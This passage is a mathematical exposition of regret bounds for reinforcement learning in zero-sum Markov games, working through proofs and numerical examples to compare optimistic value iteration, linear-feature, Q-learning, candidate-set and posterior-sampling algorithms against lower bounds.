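$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h^k-P_h\big)(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big|\le\beta\big(N_h^k(s,a,b)\big).$$

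The rest of the proof assumes that this event holds. If the rewards are unknown and noisy, the learner estimates them by averages and adds a second bonus of order $\sqrt{\log(\cdot)/n}$, which is smaller than the first.

### The optimistic values are never too low

The claim is that $\bar V_h^k(s)\ge V_h^*(s)$ for every state, step and episode. After the last step both sides are zero. Suppose the inequality holds at step $h+1$, and write

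$$Q_h^*(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^*(s')$$

for the matrix in the minimax recursion. If the cap applies to a cell, then $\bar Q_h^k=H-h+1$, and no true value is larger. Otherwise

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b)&=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h^k(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\bar V_{h+1}^k(s')+\beta\big(N_h^k(s,a,b)\big)\\
&\ge r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\bar V_{h+1}^k(s')\\
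&\ge Q_h^*(s,a,b).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because the bonus covers the estimation error, and the second follows from the induction hypothesis. Every entry of the optimistic matrix is therefore at least as large as the corresponding true entry. Raising the entries of a matrix game cannot lower its value, so $\bar V_h^k(s)\ge V_h^*(s)$.

Summing over episodes turns regret against an unknown benchmark into a gap that involves only the learner's own estimate:

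$$\mathrm{NR}_K=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^*(s_1^k)\Big)-G_K\;\le\;\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\bar V_1^k(s_1^k)\Big)-G_K,$$

where $G_K$ is again the learner's total expected reward.

### The step that lets the opponent change freely

Because $\mu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$ is a maximin distribution for the optimistic matrix, every column gives it at least $\bar V_h^k(s)$. An average over columns is never below the smallest column, so

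$$\bar V_h^k(s)=\min_b\sum_a\mu_h^k(a\mid s)\,\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h^k,\,b\sim\nu_h^k}\big[\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b)\big].$$

The inequality holds for every distribution $\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$ and does not refer to earlier episodes. The opponent may therefore choose $\nu^k$ after seeing $\mu^k$ and switch to an entirely different policy in the next episode. A proof that relied on predicting the opponent would need to limit how fast its policy changes.

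The opponent's policy need not be Markov either, for the same reason that the minimax policy is safe against history-dependent opponents.

State $x$ of the matching game shows what the inequality amounts to in numbers. There the learner earns 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose it does not know this and estimates each reward by its average plus a simplified bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, capped at 1. Suppose also that each of the two mismatches has come up 25 times, so each has a bonus of 0.2. The matches have an average of 1 already, so the cap absorbs their bonus. With the learner's actions as rows, the optimistic table is

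$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The optimistic game's maximin policy is a fair coin flip, and its value is 0.6, compared with a true value of 0.5. Whichever action the opponent takes, the learner mismatches it half the time, when the bonus is 0.2, and matches it the other half, when the bonus is zero. The average bonus is therefore 0.1, which equals the gap between the optimistic and true values.

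In this table the learner's policy happens to be right, so it loses nothing. It can lose when the counts are uneven. Say that the learner has played 1 against the opponent's 2 on 100 occasions, but has played 2 against the opponent's 1 only 4 times. The bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value is now about 0.68, and the learner plays action 1 with probability $5/14\approx0.36$, because it overrates action 2. An opponent who knows the game responds with action 1 and holds the learner to 0.36, a loss of 0.14. The average bonus is $0.64\times0.5\approx0.32$, which again equals the gap between the optimistic value and what the learner earns. The opponent can inflict this loss only by playing action 1, which makes the overrated pair come up almost two times in three and so lets the learner correct its estimate. After 12 more occurrences of the pair, its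 bonus is 0.25, the learner plays action 1 with probability 0.45, and the loss falls to 0.05.

### The gap unrolls into bonuses

It remains to compare the optimistic table with the true game from above. The estimate can be too high by at most the bonus, and the algorithm then adds the bonus on top, so

$$\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b)\le r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\bar V_{h+1}^k(s')+c_h^k(s,a,b),$$

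where $c_h^k(s,a,b)=\min\{H,\,2\beta(N_h^k(s,a,b))\}$. The minimum with $H$ is legitimate because no entry of the table exceeds $H$.

Insert this into the maximin inequality and subtract the value of the policies that the players actually use, which satisfies the same recursion with equality and without the last term:

$$\bar V_h^k(s)-V_h^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s)\le\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h^k,\,b\sim\nu_h^k}\Big[c_h^k(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\big(\bar V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\big)(s')\Big].$$

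The gap at step $h$ is at most the bonus term there plus the expected gap at the next state. Applying the inequality $H$ times leaves only bonus terms on top of the learner's expected reward:

$$\bar V_1^k(s_1^k)\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H c_h^k(s_h^k,a_h^k,b_h^k)\Big]+V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1^k).$$

The expectation is over the path that the two policies generate in episode $k$, so estimation errors in cells off that path contribute nothing, however large they are.

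The whole matching game gives a check. Suppose that after 200 episodes each pair of actions has occurred 50 times at $s_1$ and 25 times at each of $x$ and $y$, and keep the simplified bonus of $1/\sqrt n$. As before, $\bar V(x)=0.6$. At $y$ every reward is 0 and every bonus is 0.2, so $\bar V(y)=0.2$. At $s_1$ the bonus is $1/\sqrt{50}\approx0.14$, which makes the matching entries 0.74 and the others 0.34. The optimistic value of the game is therefore 0.54, while the true value is 0.25. The learner tosses a fair coin at $s_1$ and so reaches $x$ and $y$ equally often. Along its path it meets an average bonus of

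$$0.14+\tfrac12\times0.1+\tfrac12\times0.2=0.29,$$

which is the whole gap. Bonuses count once here rather than twice because the averages happen to be exact. The factor 2 in the general bound allows for averages that are too high.

### Adding up the bonuses

The last display contains an expectation for each episode, but the counts grow along the paths that actually occur. Within an episode the terms $c_h^k$ add up to at most $H^2$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences where each term may depend on the past. It shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, replacing the expectations with realised sums adds at most $H^2\sqrt{K\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ over all episodes. Xie and colleagues make this replacement one step at a time and get a smaller term, of order $H\sqrt T=H^{3/2}\sqrt K$, but neither term dominates the final bound.

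Now group the realised terms by cell. Consider a cell $(h,s,a,b)$ that comes up $n$ times in all. Its first visit costs at most $H$. Each later visit costs at most $2\beta(i)$, where $i$ is the number of visits so far, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}2\beta(i)=H\sqrt{2\iota}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac1{\sqrt i}\le 2\sqrt2\,H\sqrt{\iota\, n}.$$

At each step $h$ there are at most $SAB$ cells, and their visit counts add up to exactly $K$, because every episode visits one cell per step. The sum of $\sqrt n$ over the cells is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\sqrt{SABK}$. Summing over the $H$ steps and adding the first visits and the Azuma–Hoeffding term, we get, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

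$$\mathrm{NR}_K\le 2\sqrt2\,H^2\sqrt{SABK\,\iota}+H^2SAB+H^2\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\ln\tfrac1\delta}.$$

Since $\iota$ is $S$ up to logarithms, this is $\tilde O(H^2S\sqrt{ABK})$ for large $K$.

The constants make the bound loose. In the matching game, with $H=S=A=B=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side falls below the trivial bound of $K/4$ only after nearly 400,000 episodes. The square root is also a worst-case bound, and it doesn't reflect how much the sum of the terms $c_h^k$ varies between opponents. The learner can compute the realised sum from its own counts, and it may be much smaller than the worst case, for instance when play keeps returning to a few cells.

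The uniform bound over functions contributes an avoidable factor of $\sqrt S$. Optimism needs accuracy only for the fixed function $V_{h+1}^*$, because $\hat P_h^k\bar V_{h+1}^k\ge\hat P_h^k V_{h+1}^*$ by the induction hypothesis, and for a fixed function a bonus of order $H\sqrt{\log(\cdot)/n}$ is enough. The proof above also uses the uniform bound to limit how much the table overshoots, and a finer treatment of that step removes the extra factor. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) obtained a similar improvement for self-play, reducing the dependence on table size of the number of episodes needed to find a near-equilibrium from order $S^2AB$ to order $SAB$.

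### What goes wrong without a bonus

Suppose the learner skipped the bonus and played the maximin policy of its plain estimates. Take a game with one state and one step and the following rewards, with the learner's actions as rows:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner can guarantee 0.5 per round by always playing action 1. Suppose it knows every entry except the top left, and the opponent plays action 1 until the top-left pair has come up once. In one run in ten, the learner sees a reward of 0. Its estimated matrix then has 0.5 in the two mismatched cells and 0 elsewhere, so its maximin policy plays each action with probability 1/2. From then on the opponent plays action 2, and the learner earns 0.25 per round instead of 0.5, a loss of 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. The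 learner cannot correct its estimate however long it plays, because the opponent never plays action 1 again.

After a single observation the bonus is 1, so the learner treats the top-left entry as 1. It plays action 1 and earns 0.5 in every round. Its estimate of the top-left entry may be far too high, but the error does no harm while the opponent avoids that column, and if the opponent returns to it, the learner collects data.

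Being optimistic only in some rounds is not enough. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, studied Thompson sampling, which draws a random game from the learner's current beliefs in each round and plays that game's maximin policy. In their counterexample, the learner is unsure about one entry, and the opponent always plays its equilibrium action, which never reveals that entry. Rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, the game is the table above with a top-left entry that is truly 1 but that the learner thinks is equally likely to be 0. In half the rounds, the learner draws the game with the 0 and plays each action with probability 1/2. It therefore plays action 2 a quarter of the time and loses 0.5 whenever it does, so its average loss stays at 1/8 however long it plays. They point out that in single-player problems, Thompson sampling can lose heavily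 in a round only if it also learns something about the best action. An opponent can make the learner keep losing without revealing that information.

O'Donoghue and colleagues proved the one-state version of the bound for the algorithm with bonuses on every cell. With noisy rewards whose means lie in $[0,1]$, expected regret is at most $1+2\sqrt{ABK\ln(2ABK^2)}$ against any opponent. Their proof is the one above without the backward induction and the unrolling, since there is no next state.

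### The algorithm really does lose this much

*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) shows that the bound of order $\sqrt K$ is tight for this algorithm even on easy games. Its example is a matrix with $2/3$ and $1/3$ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, for which the learner's minimax policy plays action 1 with probability $1/3$ and the value is $2/9$.

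In their construction the opponent plays close to its own equilibrium for about half the rounds. That makes the learner visit the four cells roughly in the proportions 1 : 2 : 2 : 4. With 10,000 rounds in total, the cell with reward $2/3$ has about 556 visits by then, the cell with reward $1/3$ has about 2,222, and the other two have about 1,111 each. Their version of the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln(8K^2)/n}$ for a two-by-two game, which gives an optimistic table of approximately

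$$\begin{pmatrix}0.94&0.19\\0.19&0.47\end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner's maximin policy for this table plays action 1 with probability 0.27 instead of 0.33. The opponent switches to its best response, action 1, and the learner earns 0.18 per round instead of 0.22. Since the counts are in the hundreds and thousands, each new observation barely changes the table, and the distortion lasts for a number of rounds proportional to $K$. The loss per round is of order $\sqrt{\log K/K}$, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt{K\log K}$.

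Maiti and colleagues also give a different algorithm for two-by-two games whose regret grows only polylogarithmically in the number of rounds, with constants that depend on the matrix. So the square-root regret on this matrix comes from playing the maximin policy of a table with raised entries, and a better algorithm avoids it. No algorithm can avoid it over all Markov games, because of the lower bound for MDPs.

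### Where the factor $B$ comes from

The number of the opponent's actions enters the bound through the pigeonhole step, which gives each pair $(a,b)$ its own counter. Consider one state and one step. If the opponent always plays the same action, the learner's $K$ observations fall into $A$ cells, and the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over all visits is at most $2\sqrt{AK}$. If the opponent spreads its play evenly over $B$ actions, the same observations may fall into $AB$ cells with $K/(AB)$ visits each, and the sum is about

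$$AB\times2\sqrt{\frac{K}{AB}}=2\sqrt{ABK}.$$

Observations from one column give the learner no information about the others, so it must learn each column from scratch. More precisely, the factor is the number of actions the opponent uses, because unplayed columns add no terms to the sum, though $B$ still appears inside a logarithm.

The factor matters most when "the opponent" represents several players. With four of them and ten actions each, $B=10{,}000$, so the bound is 100 times what it would be against an opponent with one action, and the learner needs 10,000 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* reports a similar increase in a setting where the opponent reacts consistently to the learner's policy. Its bound exceeds the lower bound for single-agent problems by a factor of $H\sqrt{AB}$, which the paper attributes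 to the need to learn the opponent's moves.

This dependence on $B$ is avoidable. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proved a regret bound of $\tilde O(H^{3/2}S_{\text{tot}}\sqrt{AK})$ for a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions. The same bound holds for a learner who can see them, since that learner can ignore them. However, Liu and colleagues' algorithm is not computationally efficient, whereas optimistic minimax value iteration solves a modest number of linear programs per episode.

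The learner must see the opponent's actions to run this section's algorithm, since otherwise it would not know which cell to update. Tian and colleagues observe that the same problem rules out any method that keeps a table over states and both players' actions.

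## Other algorithms for visible actions and the size of their bounds

Optimistic minimax value iteration keeps a counter for every step, state and pair of actions, and adds a bonus that depends on the count. Other algorithms for visible actions replace the counters, the bonus, or both. Most of them build a table at least as favourable to the learner as the true one and play its maximin policy, so they also work against an opponent who changes policy freely. Their regret bounds differ by large powers of $S$, $A$ and $B$, and one published bound is wrong.

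### Two forerunners

R-MAX, the algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, fixes a number $m$ in advance. Until a state and a pair of actions have occurred together $m$ times, the learner optimistically assumes that they lead to the highest possible reward from then on. After that, it treats the observed averages as exact.

Tian and colleagues note that R-MAX has no regret guarantee in general, and a game with one state and one step shows why. Each of the $AB$ cells can cost the learner up to 1 per visit until it has $m$ visits, which makes at most $ABm$ in total. Afterwards the averages are off by about $1/\sqrt m$. The learner no longer corrects them, so it may lose about that much in every remaining round. The total is about

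$$ABm+\frac{K}{\sqrt m},$$

which grows in proportion to $K$ if $m$ stays the same. A learner who knows $K$ can choose $m$ to balance the two terms, and its regret is then of order $(AB)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. For $A=B=2$ and a million rounds, the best choice is $m=2{,}500$, and the total is 30,000. A bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, which shrinks with every visit, adds up to at most $2\sqrt{ABK}=4{,}000$ over the same rounds.

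UCSG, Wei and colleagues' algorithm for games that never restart, reduces its optimism gradually. It extends UCRL2, an algorithm for single-agent problems. For a state and pair of actions with $n$ visits, the learner considers every distribution over next states within about $\sqrt{S/n}$ of the observed frequencies and plans with the most favourable one.

The bound depends on the diameter $D$, which limits the expected time to get from any state to any other. Being in a bad state instead of a good one lowers the learner's total reward by at most about $D$, because the learner can move to the good state in that time. Shifting $\sqrt{S/n}$ of probability towards good states therefore raises an entry by at most about $D\sqrt{S/n}$, which is the bonus from value iteration with $D$ in place of $H$. The main term of the regret bound is of order $DS\sqrt{ABT}$. Xie and colleagues point out that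 planning takes a lot of computation, because the search over distributions enlarges the state and action spaces.

### Regression on features

A learner that counts visits learns nothing about a state it has never seen. OMNI-VI, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, shares information between states by assuming a linear structure. A known function $\phi$ describes each triple $(s,a,b)$ by $d$ numbers, its features, and there are unknown $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h$ such that

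$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

Whatever value function $\bar V_{h+1}$ the learner currently uses, the expected reward plus the expected next value is then also linear in $\phi$. The learner can estimate its coefficients by regularised least squares on the data from earlier episodes. Write $\phi_\tau$ for the features that came up at step $h$ of episode $\tau$, $r_\tau$ for the reward and $s'_\tau$ for the next state. Before episode $k$ the learner computes

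$$\Lambda=I+\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,\qquad w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\big(r_\tau+\bar V_{h+1}^k(s'_\tau)\big),$$

and fills in its table with

$$\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b)=\phi^\top w+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},$$

clipped to the range of possible values. The rest is the same as in value iteration: solve the matrix game at each state and play the maximin distribution.

The second term, the elliptical bonus, is smaller when the learner has more data in the direction of $\phi$. Suppose $d=2$, and the learner has seen the features $(1,0)$ 99 times and $(0,1)$ 3 times. Then $\Lambda$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and the square root is 0.1 for triples with features $(1,0)$ and 0.5 for triples with features $(0,1)$. For a triple with features $(0.6,0.8)$ that has never occurred, it is about 0.40, well below its value of 1 with no data.

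The assumption is on the transitions because linear minimax values alone would not be enough. The regression target contains the learner's estimate $\bar V_{h+1}^k$, and the expected target must be linear even when this estimate is far from $V_{h+1}^*$.

With $\beta$ of order $dH$, up to logarithms, Xie and colleagues prove regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^3T})=\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$ with high probability, for any opponent and any starting states. The bound depends on the number of features $d$ but not on the number of states. It also covers turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state and the learner replaces each matrix game with a maximum or a minimum.

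An ordinary table is the special case in which $\phi$ has $d=SAB$ coordinates, with a 1 in the triple's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Then $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a triple with $N$ visits. This bonus shrinks at the right rate as $N$ grows, but it is far too large. The proof requires a bound that holds for all value functions the algorithm could produce, and these have about $d^2$ parameters, most of them in $\Lambda^{-1}$. This puts a factor of $d=SAB$ into $\beta$, compared with $\sqrt S$ in the tabular proof. With 100 states and ten actions per player, the bonus is about 1,000 times as large as in the tabular proof, and the regret bound becomes $\sqrt{H^4S^3A^3B^3K}$.

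### Nash Q-learning and its outdated targets

Optimistic Nash Q-learning saves memory by storing no transition counts. Bai and colleagues introduced it for self-play, and Tian and colleagues adapted it to an opponent the learner does not control. The table starts at $H$ everywhere. When $(s,a,b)$ comes up for the $t$-th time at step $h$, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the learner changes that one entry:

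$$\bar Q_h(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\bar Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\big(r+\bar V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

The bonus $\beta_t$ is of order $\sqrt{H^3/t}$ up to logarithms. The learner then solves the matrix game at $s$ again, so it solves $H$ matrix games per episode, compared with $HS$ for value iteration. With $H=10$, $S=100$ and $A=B=10$, the table has 100,000 entries, while there could be 10 million transition counts.

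The learning rate $\alpha_t$ gives more weight to recent visits than a plain average would. After $t$ visits, the first $n$ together have a weight of about $(n/t)^{H+1}$, so for $H=10$ the first half of the data has almost no influence. Each target's weights over all later visits add up to $1+1/H$, so errors grow by at most that factor per step and by a factor of less than $e$ over the whole episode.

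Tian and colleagues state that the regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^5SABK})$ with high probability against any opponent, but their proof contains an error and the bound is false. The proof treats the difference between $V_h^*(s)$ and the true entry $Q_h^*(s,a,b)$ for the actions played as mean-zero noise. That would be correct if both players drew their actions from equilibrium policies. Against a weak opponent, the entries for the actions played are better than $V_h^*(s)$ on average, and the differences accumulate.

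The proof uses this step to conclude that the total gap between $\bar V$ and $V^*$ grows only like $\sqrt K$. But at state $x$ of the matching game, the gap may not shrink. If the opponent always plays 1 there, the learner never sees the second column, so that column's entries stay at their high initial values. The optimistic value $\bar V(x)$ then settles at 1, while $V^*(x)=1/2$.

This gap does no harm while the opponent remains weak, because the learner really does earn 1 at $x$. It causes trouble if the opponent improves later. Take a game with two steps and these rewards at the first one, where $x$ is the matching state:

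| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 0, then move to $x$ | 0.5, then nothing |
| Learner plays 2 | 0, then nothing | 0.6, then nothing |

The minimax value is 0.5. The learner guarantees this value by playing 1, since $x$ has value 1/2, and the opponent can hold the learner to it by playing 1 and then choosing its action at $x$ by a fair coin toss.

Suppose the opponent plays both actions at the first step until the bonuses there are small, and then always plays 1. At $x$, the opponent plays 1 during the first half of the $K$ episodes and tosses a fair coin during the second half. In the first half, the learner's top-left entry is about 1. The learner's maximin policy plays action 1 with probability $6/11\approx0.55$ and earns about 0.55 per episode, slightly more than the minimax value.

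After the change, the learner soon finds out that $x$ is worth 1/2. But its estimate of the top-left entry averages old and new values of $\bar V(x)$. The estimate therefore stays too high for a number of episodes proportional to $K$, so the learner plays action 1 too rarely. Immediately after the change it earns only 0.27 per episode. Over the second half it loses about $0.048K$, having gained only $0.023K$ in the first half. For large $K$ its regret is about $0.025K$, which exceeds any bound of order $\sqrt K$.

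Optimistic minimax value iteration avoids this problem because it recomputes every entry from the current $\bar V$ before each episode. OMNI-VI recomputes its regression targets in the same way. Both algorithms need more computation as a result.

### A set of candidate tables

Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, allow much more general function classes than linear ones. The learner starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate tables, which might be the outputs of a neural network. Each candidate $f$ assigns a number $f_h(s,a,b)$ to every triple and step, and solving its matrix games gives a value $V_{f,h}(s)$ for every state. The algorithm, GOLF_with_Exploiter, discards candidates that disagree with the data. It keeps $f$ only if, at every step $h$,

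$$\sum_{\tau<k}\big(f_h(s_\tau,a_\tau,b_\tau)-r_\tau-V_{f,h+1}(s'_\tau)\big)^2\;\le\;\min_{g}\sum_{\tau<k}\big(g(s_\tau,a_\tau,b_\tau)-r_\tau-V_{f,h+1}(s'_\tau)\big)^2+\beta.$$

Here $g$ ranges over a second class of functions, which must contain the expected target for every candidate. The true table $Q^*$ differs from its targets only because the next state is random, so no $g$ can fit them much better, and $Q^*$ stays in the set with high probability. Among the remaining candidates, the learner picks the one with the highest value at the starting state and plays its maximin policy. This choice replaces the bonus, because the chosen value is at least the minimax value as long as $Q^*$ is in the set. Unlike OMNI-VI, the algorithm needs every episode to start in the same state.

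The regret proof again unrolls the gap along the path the players follow, but its terms are now the errors of the chosen candidate. To bound their sum, Jin, Liu and Yu define the online Bellman-Eluder dimension, which measures how often a candidate that fits the earlier data can still have a large error on new data. It is roughly the length of the longest list of triples in which, for every triple, some candidate has a total squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on the earlier triples but an error above $\varepsilon$ on this one. For a plain table the list has at most $SAB$ entries, because no triple can appear twice. A candidate with an error above $\varepsilon$ on a repeated triple would already have a total squared error above $\varepsilon^2$ on the earlier triples. For $d$ linear features the dimension is about $d$.

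If the dimension is $d$ and the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$ with high probability. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the bound is larger by a factor of $H$. The tolerance $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For linear classes this logarithm is about $d$, so the bound with rewards of up to 1 per step is $H^2d\sqrt K$, which is smaller than OMNI-VI's by a factor of $\sqrt d$. In the tabular case it is $\sqrt{H^4S^2A^2B^2K}$.

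The name comes from the self-play version, which computes a second player, the exploiter, to attack the learner's current policy. Against a real opponent, the algorithm omits the exploiter. The self-play result for games with rich observations, where a huge number of observed states stand for a few underlying ones, does not carry over to online play. The self-play algorithm for these games makes both players act at random at some steps, and an online learner cannot make its opponent do that.

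The main drawback is that finding the best surviving candidate is a computationally hard optimisation problem. Jin, Liu and Yu describe finding an efficient method as an open problem even with a single agent.

### Random draws in place of a bonus

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* replaces optimism with Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. The learner starts with a prior distribution over games and updates it by Bayes' rule after each episode. In each episode, it draws one game from the current distribution and plays its strategy from an equilibrium of that game.

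Let $v(M)$ be the minimax value of a game $M$, and $J_M(\mu,\nu)$ the learner's expected total reward when the players use $\mu$ and $\nu$ in it. Write $M^*$ for the true game and $M^k$ for the one drawn before episode $k$. Given everything that has happened so far, $M^k$ and $M^*$ have the same distribution, so on average they have the same value. The learner's policy $\mu^k$ secures $v(M^k)$ in the drawn game whatever the opponent does, so $v(M^k)\le J_{M^k}(\mu^k,\nu^k)$. Together these give

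$$\mathbb E\big[v(M^*)-J_{M^*}(\mu^k,\nu^k)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[J_{M^k}(\mu^k,\nu^k)-J_{M^*}(\mu^k,\nu^k)\big].$$

The right-hand side compares two games under the same pair of policies. As with bonuses, only uncertainty about the entries that the players visit contributes. Summing over episodes bounds the expected regret by $37HS\sqrt{ABKH\log(SABKH)}$. Up to logarithms this is $\sqrt{H^3S^2ABK}$, which has one fewer factor of $H$ under the root than the bound for optimistic value iteration. The improvement comes from assuming that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so that all $H$ steps supply data for the same entries.

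The expectation also averages over the prior, which explains how the theorem can hold despite the counterexample of O'Donoghue and colleagues. In that example, the opponent always plays action 2, so the learner never finds out whether the top-left entry is 1 or 0. The learner earns 3/8 per round in either case, but the value of the game is 1/2 if the entry is 1 and 1/4 if it is 0. Averaged over the two equally likely games, the regret is zero, although it grows in proportion to $K$ when the entry is 1.

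The cancellation depends on the opponent behaving the same way in both games. Suppose the opponent knows the entry, plays action 2 if it is 1, and tosses a fair coin if it is 0. When the entry is 0, the learner earns exactly the game's value, so its expected regret over the prior is $K/16$. The theorem excludes this opponent because it covers only opponents whose policies depend only on the history of play. The guarantees for value iteration and OMNI-VI also cover an opponent who knows the game.

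The paper's simulations include such an opponent. Two players chase each other on a $3\times3$ grid for ten steps per episode, and the learner's reward is its distance from the other player. Over 50 runs, regret was highest against an opponent that knew the game and played its equilibrium, and lowest against one that estimated the learner's habits and responded to them. The grid is a mild test because the opponent's action does not affect the learner's movements, so the opponent cannot hide how those movements work.

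*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* argues that posterior sampling needs less computation than optimism because the learner solves one game instead of searching a set. This is an advantage over UCSG and GOLF_with_Exploiter. Tabular value iteration with bonuses needs a similar amount of computation to posterior sampling, since it solves the same number of matrix games per episode.

### How far the bounds are from the lower bound

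Markov games inherit from MDPs a lower bound of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ if transition probabilities can differ between steps. A simple construction shows where the factors come from. The learner starts in a waiting state. During the first half of the episode it decides when to leave and which of about $S$ rooms to enter, and there it picks one of $A$ actions. With probability 1/2 it then reaches a state that gives reward 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise it reaches a state that gives no reward. For a single combination of time, room and action, the probability of reaching the rewarding state is slightly higher, $1/2+\varepsilon$.

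There are about $HSA$ combinations, and the learner can try only one per episode. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each to recognise the special one, so if $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{HSA/K}$, it cannot reliably find that combination in $K$ episodes. It loses about $\varepsilon H$ per episode, so its total regret is of order $HK\sqrt{HSA/K}=\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

The table below compares the upper bounds for tabular games with this lower bound. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes $H=10$, $S=100$ and $A=B=10$.

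| Algorithm | In place of exact knowledge | Regret bound | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic minimax value iteration | Counts and a bonus per cell | $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$ | 100 |
| OMNI-VI | Regression and an elliptical bonus | $\sqrt{H^4S^3A^3B^3K}$ | 100,000 |
| GOLF_with_Exploiter | Most favourable surviving candidate | $\sqrt{H^4S^2A^2B^2K}$ | 1,000 |
| Posterior sampling | Random draw from the posterior | $\sqrt{H^3S^2ABK}$ in expectation | 100 |

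For posterior sampling, the multiple is relative to the smaller lower bound $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$, which applies if transition probabilities are the same at every step. The multiples for OMNI-VI and GOLF_with_Exploiter are large because these are general methods applied to tabular games. They are meant for games with too many states to list in a table.

Of the extra factors, $\sqrt B$ is avoidable, as the square-root bound of Liu and colleagues for hidden actions shows.

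In single-agent problems, a bonus based on variance also removes a factor of $\sqrt H$. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$, and the variances of the next-state values during the episode cannot add up to more than that. Hoeffding's inequality instead allows the value of the next state to vary over the whole range from 0 to $H$ at every step, in which case the variances could add up to order $H^3$. Xie and colleagues suggest using a variance-based bonus to improve their own bound.

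The proof that removes the extra $\sqrt S$ in self-play does not apply directly to optimistic minimax value iteration against an uncontrolled opponent. That proof treats the fixed function $V^*$ separately from the gap between $\bar V$ and $V^*$, and it relies on the gap shrinking as the algorithm collects data. An uncontrolled opponent can keep the gap from shrinking, for example by always playing 1 at $x$. Removing the $\sqrt S$ in this setting takes a different proof.

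## Why low regret does not yield a minimax policy

Nash-value regret measures what the learner earns against the opponent it faces, but a minimax policy must also do well against opponents the learner has never met. Optimistic minimax value iteration has regret of order at most $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes in every game, yet its policy can still be far from minimax after a million episodes.

### Profiting from a weak opponent

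Take state $x$ of the matching game again, with the simplified bonus $1/\sqrt n$ and 25 observations of each mismatch. From now on the opponent plays only action 1. The learner keeps collecting data on its own two actions against that column, so those bonuses vanish. The pair in which the learner plays 1 and the opponent plays 2 never comes up again, and it keeps its bonus of 0.2. The optimistic table tends to

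$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A learner who plays action 1 with probability $p$ expects a payoff of $p$ in the first column and $0.2p+(1-p)$ in the second. These are equal at $p=5/9$, the maximin policy. The learner therefore earns $5/9\approx0.556$ per visit, more than the minimax value of 0.5, and its regret over 10,000 visits is about $-556$. If the opponent switched to action 2, the same policy would earn only $4/9\approx0.444$ per visit.

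If the learner kept learning after the switch, it would soon correct the overrated entry, and the regret bound accounts for the reward lost in the meantime. But if someone stopped training and used the final policy elsewhere, that policy would fall short of the minimax value.

The shortfall is larger if the opponent has never played 2. Both entries in the second column then stay at the cap of 1, and the learner's maximin policy is "always 1". This policy earns 1 on every visit, twice the minimax value, but guarantees a payoff of only 0.

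No other algorithm could avoid this problem, because the same observations fit a state where action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0 whatever the opponent does. If the learner ends up playing 1 with probability $p\ge1/2$, its guaranteed payoff is $p-1/2$ short of the value in the matching state and $1-p$ short in the other. These shortfalls add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. If $p<1/2$, the shortfall in the other state exceeds 1/2. Jin, Liu and Yu make the general point in *The Power of Exploiter* that playing against a very weak adversary cannot teach a learner Nash policies.

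### Exploitability and the duality gap

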